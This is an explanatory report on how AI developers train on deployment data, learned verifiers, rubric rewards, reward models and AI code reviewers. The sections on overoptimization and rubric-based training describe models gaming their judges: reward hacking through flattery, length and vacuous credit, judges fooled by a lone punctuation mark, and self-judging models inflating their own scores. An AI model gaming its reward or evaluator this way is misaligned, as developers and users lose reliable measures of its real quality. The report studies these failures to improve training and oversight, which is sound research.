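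Large organisations often withhold their data from training. Defra, the UK's environment department, tells staff in its *Cursor* guidance not to use the standard mode for government work, and notes that business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default. Washington State University generally limits Copilot on its code to business licences that GitHub excludes from training, according to its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the kind of concern that makes customers cautious. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026.

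These rules probably leave developers with too much data from hobbyists and individual programmers and too little from large companies. Law and medicine are likely to have a worse shortage, because so much of their work is confidential. The loop may therefore favour software for reasons that have little to do with how easily people can check it.

### Practice environments as a substitute

Developers may not need much customer data if they can build good enough simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments are still the main way to train models like Composer. GRPO compares repeated attempts at the same task, which a simulated environment can supply. A customer usually wants only one patch, and feedback from customers is noisier because each one's task is different.

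Users are the hardest thing to simulate because they may change their minds or leave out half the request. Data from real use avoids that problem. It also shows developers which tasks people bring, so they can build practice versions of them.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it showing how programmers and agents work together. The model was also trained in environments that large groups of agents built after engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Using agents to build environments also creates a feedback loop, because an older model helps train the next, but this loop doesn't need customers. It still favours work that is easy to check, because someone has to specify the check.

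Grok 4.5 was not clearly ahead of its competitors despite this user data. When the model came out in July 2026, SpaceXAI said it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). This is weak evidence against the importance of deployment data, because the companies also differ in computing power, model size and training methods.

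### Patel's case for learning on the job

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that practice environments will not be enough, because the most valuable information appears only in deployment, when a model encounters a particular organisation and makes real mistakes. Laboratories use perhaps 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and Patel thinks they waste most of what the models could learn from this work.

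A model can already learn within a session from earlier text kept in its context, but Patel argues that lasting lessons have to reach the weights because context takes too much memory. In Meta's older Llama 3 70B model, each token in context takes up about 320 kilobytes, so 100 million tokens of experience would need 32 terabytes. However, ordinary training needs many examples to change the weights usefully. Cursor Tab can learn from its users because it learns the same thing from all of them, whereas one company's procedures may appear in only a few sessions.

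Patel's most concrete proposal is self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the original model to match the predictions of the copy that has the whole session in its context. This gives feedback on every token and doesn't require an automatic checker. Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build simulations of its job and practise in them. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up, after which the model would absorb what it had learned.

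If self-distillation worked, it would weaken the claim that domains where work is easy to check gain most from feeding delegated work back into training, because a week of writing strategy memos could improve a model too. But self-distillation copies whatever the model picked up during the session, including mistakes nobody noticed. A thumbs up at the end of the week is a poor safeguard, for the same reason it was a poor reward for GPT-4o.

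One reply to Patel, which he also discusses, is that better ways of storing context may let a model keep six months of work available without changing its weights. Another is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. In the earlier *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but answers that most jobs also need skills specific to one company. Other critics think developers could already update models from deployment and mostly don't because it is inconvenient and the gains would be small. Cursor's results fit that view fairly well, although they come from short coding interactions, where practice environments were already good.

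Frequent updates also carry a safety risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model that learns while serving users can drift from the version its developer tested.

### A model of two domains

A small model shows what the loop needs in order to compound. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that software and strategy memos both start with a 10-point gain in AI capability, perhaps from better practice environments. The gain leads people to delegate more, and the developer trains on the extra work that comes back with a reliable verdict:

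next gain = last gain × *d* × *u* × *b*

- *d* is the number of extra tasks that people delegate for each point of capability, here 2,000.
- *u* is the share of those tasks that return a reliable verdict the developer may use, here 60% for software and 10% for memos.
- *b* is the capability gained from each usable verdict, here 0.001 points.

Multiplying the three gives the loop gain, *G*, which is 1.2 for software and 0.2 for memos.

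| Round | Software gain | Software total | Memo gain | Memo total | Software's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 36.4 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 24 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 53.7 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 41.2 |

The loop compounds when *G* is above 1, because each gain is larger than the last. When *G* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − *G*).

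Suppose half the software customers withhold their data. *u* falls to 30% and *G* to 0.6, so software's total never passes 25 points. That is still twice the total for memos, so a fading loop can produce a lasting lead, but the lead stops growing. *G* can also fall as a model improves, because the model learns little from tasks it already does well. If the number of usable verdicts needed for a point of capability rose from 1,000 to 1,500, software's original *G* of 1.2 would drop to 0.8.

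Transfer between domains also changes the result. If a quarter of each software gain carried over to memos, the gains in memos would settle at about 30% of those in software and grow at the same percentage rate. Memos would fall further behind in points but keep improving as long as software did.

The model assumes that the AI learns anything new only from extra delegation. If a steady flow of familiar work also keeps improving the AI, growth could continue even with *G* below 1.

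Nobody appears to have measured *G* for a real product. Cursor's A/B test shows that training on users' responses improved the agent, but not how much more work people delegated as a result, or whether that extra work improved the next version by as much. Jackson and colleagues mention 10- to 100-fold growth in the use of coding models, but much of that could have come from better models and wider adoption. A proper test would randomly assign some users to a version that never trains on deployment data and compare them with the other users over many updates. If the loop compounds, the gaps in capability and delegation between the two groups should widen by more with each update.

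## Learned verifiers for work without an automatic checker

Customers rarely send back a reliable verdict on strategy memos, so developers have little feedback to train on. Where no automatic checker exists, a developer can instead train a learned verifier, a model that scores outputs during training. It can score thousands of memos in the time a manager takes to read a few, so it meets Wei's conditions of speed and scale, but its scores may not reflect the memos' real quality. If learned verifiers were as reliable as good tests, easily checked domains would lose much of their advantage in training.

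### Ways to score open-ended work

| Method | Input | Process | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | An answer | A network trained on people's choices rates it | One number | Favours length and neat formatting |
| Model as judge | One answer, or two to compare | A general language model follows marking instructions | A mark or a preference | Passes empty or flattering answers |
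| Reasoning verifier | An answer | A model writes a critique before it decides | A critique and a mark | Costs more and may be no better for training |
| Rubric | An answer and a list of criteria | A model checks the answer against the list | A weighted total or overall mark | Ignores whatever the list leaves out |
| Reference likelihood | The model's reasoning and a known good answer | A program measures how likely the reasoning makes that answer | A probability | Undervalues good answers that differ from the reference |
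| Redesigned task | Outputs from a game with a hidden fact | Players guess the fact from the outputs | A right or wrong guess | May reward something other than quality |

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives the answers scores, *r_A* and *r_B*, and training fits the scores to those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_A* − *r_B*))

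If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If they prefer it 90% of the time, training moves the scores further apart. The trained model can then score new answers without people. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting.

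A developer can use an existing language model as a judge, without special training, by asking it to rate an answer or choose between two. Such judges can be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested them with ten nearly empty answers and found that GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained to resist these tricks almost never accepted the nearly empty answers.

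Some verifiers reason before they score. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own evaluation rules and a detailed critique, and other verifiers that reason longer about harder cases. Reasoning doesn't always make a verifier better for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared small trained verifiers by the Elo ratings (scores based on head-to-head comparisons) of the models trained with them. The model trained with a verifier that reasoned first peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with a verifier that answered immediately peaked at 961. In a separate test, the most accurate verifier on a fixed set of examples was not the best one for training.

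When a question has a known good answer, the developer can train a model without a judge. In *RLPR* (2025), the model writes its reasoning, and a program measures the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward. This works for answers that vary too much in wording for an exact match. But if the reference answer is that a struggling shop should cut its prices, reasoning that leads to an equally good plan to move premises will get little reward.

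### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an open-ended output. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. At that age, a fever needs urgent medical attention. The rubric below is invented, but its weights for each type of criterion come from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
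|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids suggesting medicine without a doctor's advice | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Advises regular feeds | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |

A judge marks each criterion *c_j* as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

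reward = Σ *w_j* *c_j* / Σ *w_j*

The weights add up to 3.2. Answer A meets criteria worth 1.9 and scores 0.59. Answer B meets criteria worth 2.2 and scores 0.69, although it leaves out the only advice that could save the baby's life. GRPO would make answers like B more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini judged 16 attempts at a time. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10.

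A smaller experiment with 3,500 prompts compared several sources of guidance:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

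A model wrote rubrics about as useful as people's when it had a good answer to work from, but without one its rubrics were hardly better than a plain comparison with the reference. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the main HealthBench evaluation. A model that had learned to satisfy that judge would have scored well on both.

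The method has spread well beyond small experiments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with rubric-like rewards. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's Pro model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 350 of 527 comparisons of reports written in Chinese, but this result can't show how much the rubrics contributed.

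### A proof verifier and a prover

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are an intermediate case. Lean can't read them, and an answer key can't tell a valid argument from a lucky one, but experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek-AI trained a verifier and a prover together:

1. Label: mathematicians score model-written proofs 1 if they are rigorous, 0.5 if they have minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they have a fatal flaw.
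2. Train the verifier: it reads a proof, lists the errors and gives a score. If its score is *s′* and the expert's is *s*, it earns 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.
3. Check the critiques: another model learns from expert marks to judge whether the errors in a critique are real. Without this step, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and making up the reasons.
4. Train the prover: the verifier scores its proofs. The prover also has to assess its own work.
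5. Repeat: the improved prover writes proofs with subtler errors, which become training material for the verifier.

The prover's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. The reward is 0 for a worthless proof that the prover rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose errors it describes accurately, and 1 for a perfect proof that it rates correctly. The prover therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

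Experts took longer to label proofs as the errors got subtler, so DeepSeek-AI automated the labelling. The verifier wrote many independent critiques of each proof, and further checks tested whether the errors they listed were real. If enough critiques passed these checks, the proof got the lowest score among them. If no critique found a genuine error, the proof got full marks. DeepSeek-AI sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced expert ones. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

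The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs. These results took a lot of computing because the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 critiques of each proof, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

This is strong evidence that a learned verifier can train a model on work that no automatic checker can grade. But an error in a proof is fairly easy to confirm once someone points it out. If critics listed many faults in a strategy memo, a model checking the list would find it much harder to tell which ones mattered.

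### The generation–verification gap

A model can help to train itself only if it recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. The generation–verification gap is the improvement a model gets by choosing among its own outputs with its own judgements. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

gap = average quality of the selected outputs − average quality of all outputs

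The simplest kind of judgement is a vote, which picks the model's most common answer. On the AIME, R1-Zero's most common answers scored 8.8 points higher than its single attempts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also uses voting to measure this gap. Voting works only when answers can match exactly, so it can't be used to choose among stories.

In self-training, a model learns to imitate the outputs it selected. If training works well, the new model's average output is about as good as the old model's selected outputs. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, 30% contain errors it can recognise, and 10% contain errors it can't. When it discards the errors it recognises, 60 of the remaining 70 outputs are right, or about 86%, so the gap between its selected outputs and its average output is 26 points. After perfect training on the selected outputs, the new model is also right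 86% of the time, but it can't recognise any of its remaining errors. It approves everything it writes, so the gap is zero and further training on its own selections can't correct those errors.

Song and colleagues found that the gap closed within a few rounds of self-training regardless of model size, and that the model's answers became less varied. Very small models often had no gap at the start, and most models had none on questions that mainly required recalling facts. The gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger generator. Self-training therefore needs help from outside the model's current judgement to keep going, such as expert labels, a better verifier or more computation per check.

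*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that a model that judges itself during training comes to inflate its own scores unless the developer adds safeguards. In the same study, checklist scores from learned verifiers improved results by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark exactly.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, got further in fiction by keeping the judge fixed and changing its criteria. They first confirmed that a small model could pick out its own better stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the stories the model chose from several attempts to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories it chose from.

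In training, a frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair in a group of eight stories on one criterion, such as plot. Every 100 steps, the developers added another criterion, which then made up half the reward. They chose this pace because models trained on a single criterion kept scoring higher on it, while the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In automated tests, the win rate levelled off at 55–65% after a few hundred training steps with a fixed rubric, but reached about 75% after 1,300 steps with the changing rubric. The trained model, which had 4 billion parameters, won 27.9% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, up from 1.8% before training, though it still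 lost most of them.

### Games with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, avoid scoring quality directly. Their method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), turns an open-ended task into a game in which a program knows the right answer because it set the answer itself. One version, SpyRL, has five players, all of them language models. To practise writing summaries, they play like this:

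1. Hide: the program secretly makes one player the spy and removes a continuous 20% of the spy's copy of a report. The others get the full text.
2. Write: all five players summarise the report.
3. Vote: each player reads the summaries and votes for the likeliest spy.
4. Score: voters earn a reward for naming the spy. As a writer, the spy does worse the more votes it attracts compared with the others, and the others do better when the votes fall on the spy and not on them.

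Suppose the spy gets three votes and two of the other four players get one each, so those four average 0.5 votes. The spy's writing reward is −β(3 − 0.5), or −2.5β, where β scales the rewards. The other four share a gain of 2.5β, with more going to those who got no votes. Every player therefore has a reason to write a summary that looks well informed.

The exact check covers only the vote. The writers' reward still depends on the voters' judgement of their work, but SpyRL trains the voters against a known answer. In 100 summary games and 100 story games, pieces that attracted more votes also ranked lower when GPT-4o compared their quality. The game could still teach writers bad habits, such as avoiding suspicion by cramming in details that a good summary would leave out.

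GPT-4o compared the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after SpyRL training. It rated the trained model's summaries better 75.4% of the time and its stories better 77.3% of the time. Ten doctoral students judged stories from a smaller model on 400 prompts, and preferred the trained version's stories for 80% of the prompts from one collection and 85% from the other. SpyRL performed about as well as rubric training with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost roughly $900 more in judging.

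Wang and colleagues also tested each trained model on tasks it had not practised. Training on either stories or summaries slightly improved the other. But after training on a mathematical version of the game, the model wrote worse stories, which won only 40.9% of comparisons with those it wrote before this training. Practising mathematics seems to be a poor substitute for practising writing, at least for a model that can already write.

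### When scores rise and quality falls

Any imperfect score can become misleading under enough training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then trained language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

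gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how soon the gains wear off. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at *d* = 2.7 and is back where it started by *d* = 7.4. If β is 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 20 and is nearly four times as high. Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could train against them for longer.

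Training on rubrics produces the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the trained model's answers to separate test questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A consistently generous judge could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

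One problem is that judges misread answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of criteria a model had just learned to satisfy that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. The judge sometimes gave full credit for part of a requirement, credited something the answer never stated, or accepted a related but different point. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among other ways that answers win undeserved marks.

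A stronger judge greatly reduces these errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores kept improving to the end of training. But the rubric itself can be flawed. Even with this judge, strong models given the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same models without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

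An answer can also make up for missing the essential advice by meeting easier criteria in a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

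Making the answers 42% shorter didn't help, but changing how the criteria combined did. The researchers grouped related criteria so that an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and they added conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, a developer could put urgent care and the warning about medicine in one group (1.9 points together) and everything else in another (1.3 points). Answer A would still get 0.59, while B would drop to 0.41. In the experiment, this approach raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

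Yang and colleagues randomly ignored 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on a shortcut that satisfied any one of them. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model by up to 7 points on science and 2 points on medicine. Quality still fell after its peak, though less steeply, so stopping training early would have achieved much of the same benefit.

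It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

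Only some domains suffer in this way. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the original model's, but both preferred the original model's medical answers. One likely reason is that one wrong decision can ruin a medical answer, while a small lapse rarely ruins a story.

### What people still supply

Learned verifiers have greatly reduced the number of individual outputs that people need to mark. DeepSeek-AI eventually needed no new expert labels for proofs. SpyRL never used any, although people chose what it would hide and designed its voting. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on health questions using 13 general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each question. This improved the model by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training with question-specific rubrics. But the 13 criteria came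 from HealthBench's own rubrics, so physicians had already decided what a good answer contains.

Models don't yet seem able to take over rubric writing from experts reliably. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a persistent quality gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics, and tries to narrow it by keeping criteria on which several models agree. This can filter out errors peculiar to one model, but not mistakes that all the models share.

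In law, developers can reuse decisions people have already made. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to predict court judgments, with rewards for naming the right charges, articles of law and prison terms, and uses a rubric only to score the model's searches along the way. *LexReward* (2026) instead turns a classification of what makes legal work good into rubrics and comparisons. Combining exact and rubric rewards is promising, since *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which this did better than using either alone. However, past judgments record what courts decided, while a client may need to know whether to go to court at all.

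Experts may be hardest to replace in testing the verifier. The developers could see the fall from 54.1 to 26.0 because they had kept criteria written by physicians out of training. The score usually reported in published work would have shown an improvement. A developer who trains a model to write strategy memos needs a similar independent check, but has neither agreement among experts nor quick results to base one on.

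## AI reviewers in place of human checking

An AI reviewer checks another model's output when that model is in use, either before a person looks at it or instead of a person, whereas a learned verifier scores outputs during training. If AI reviewers were cheap and reliable, people could delegate work that takes them a long time to check, and software would lose much of its lead in delegation.

Most of the evidence comes from code review, where companies already rely heavily on AI. In a study by He and colleagues, a software company added AI review to most pull requests and later began approving some of them automatically.

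### How a review pipeline works

A typical pipeline for code has four steps:

1. Produce: a coding agent writes a patch.
2. Inspect: one or more reviewing models get the original request, the patch and the rest of the project. They can search the code, run commands and write their own tests.
3. Report: each reviewer gives a verdict and lists its findings, with the most serious first.
4. Route: patches that pass go ahead. A person sees the ones that a reviewer rejected, that two reviewers disagreed about, or that a reviewer was unsure of.

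Instead of routing patches, a person can read every one and use the AI's findings as hints. The person may then catch errors the AI missed, but saves time only if the hints make reading faster. Routing saves time by letting the person skip most patches, but then no person checks those patches for errors.

### What a reviewer saves and what it misses

Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of the errors misses four. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent and catches only 50%, it misses ten. If it also flags 10% of the correct outputs, it raises eight false alarms.

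| Per 100 outputs | Independent reviewer | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 16 | 10 |
| Errors passed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 8 |
| Outputs sent to a person | 24 | 18 |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 5.3% | 12.2% |

The worse reviewer looks more efficient because it flags fewer outputs for people to check. A manager who saw only the number of flagged outputs would probably prefer it.

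In the earlier delegation example, a person's check cost $100 and caught 95% of errors. Checking all 100 outputs would cost $10,000 and miss one error. Checking only the 24 that the independent reviewer flags saves $7,600 but misses 3.8 more errors, so it is worthwhile if missing an error costs less than $2,000 more than fixing it. If the reviewer shares blind spots with the AI that produced the outputs, checking only what it flags saves $8,200 but misses 9.5 more errors than checking everything, and the limit falls to about $860.

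False alarms add to the checking that people must do. If the independent reviewer flagged half of the correct outputs instead of a tenth, a person would have to check 56 outputs out of 100.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early attempt to help people check code, was a GPT-4-type model trained to write critiques (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should find. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

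CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems than people did. Contractors who started from its critique were more thorough than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model alone.

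McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, about three-quarters of the critic's complaints didn't lead to a much lower rating, so people had to read many unhelpful critiques to find the useful ones.

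### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Current models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the rest were found later. The AI reviewer saw the original change without being told that it contained a bug.

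The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. A model from five months earlier named the bug in 47.7% of cases. Reviewers also ranked their findings well, with 89% of the bugs they found appearing among their first three findings.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure depends on their sample, which they chose so that people had caught half the bugs and missed the other half. The useful result is that the AI found 64.2% of the bugs human reviewers had missed.

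The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it doesn't show how many of the other findings were false alarms. Most of its authors work at Microsoft, which owns the Copilot software that ran the reviewers, but they did report an unflattering result. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight older models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best systems find about a third of known defects and recommends that they assist reviewers instead of deciding what to merge. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects and found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. This is harder than reviewing one change because the agent doesn't know where to look.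 A panel of AI judges rated most of the agents' other findings as real bugs.

AI reviewers asked to find more bugs also raise more false alarms. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that agents designed to identify every hidden issue could report so many spurious ones that the real ones were hard to find.

A stricter test is whether an AI reviewer can decide alone what to accept. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stronger tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. The best setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, rejected two of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones, at about 12 cents per review. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones. The model did no visible reasoning before its verdict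 in 18 of the low-effort reviews, and it accepted the patch in all 18.

If one patch in six is wrong before review, this reviewer raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. That is a real improvement for 12 cents, but almost one accepted patch in eleven is still wrong.

The reviewer may be better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. The errors were also unusually hard to catch, since each wrong patch had already passed a set of tests. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software has an AI review every code change, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

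### Comments acted on and time saved

Studies of what programmers do with AI review comments in real projects seem to conflict. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments in open-source Python projects. People had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human ones.

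The measures are very different because anyone can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, while Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the merged code had moved towards it. Neither measure is exact. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that programmers had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In another 112, the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the AI was wrong.

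Projects adopted a smaller share of the AI's suggestions than of people's, but a similar number overall, about 14,600 from the AI and 14,500 from people. This is because the AI made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. Somebody had to read or learn to ignore the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the code's size and complexity than the human ones were.

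*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only AI had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. Maintainers probably don't comment on changes they have no interest in merging, so the difference doesn't show that AI review makes code worse.

There is less evidence on whether AI reviewers save people time. The company TATA 1mg reports in *DeputyDev* (2025) that its own AI reviewer significantly shortened reviews in an experiment with more than 200 engineers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews saved experts no time and led them to find more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a related trial of AI-written fixes for problems that reviewers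 had raised. Showing the fixes to reviewers made them spend 5.5% longer on each change, but this delay disappeared when the software showed the fixes only to the code's author.

AI review hasn't clearly made human review faster. The large time savings come when people stop reviewing some changes, which is also when the problems the AI reviewer misses matter most.

### Errors that models share

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

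shared misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong outputs, and 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong outputs both miss | Uncaught errors per 100 outputs | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
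|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 1.6 | 59% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 2.0 | 51% |

One reviewer alone would leave four errors uncaught. Adding a second reviewer that tends to miss the same errors would still halve that number, but adding an independent one would cut it by four-fifths.

The two positive correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading models' internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet both models accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did so slightly more often. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

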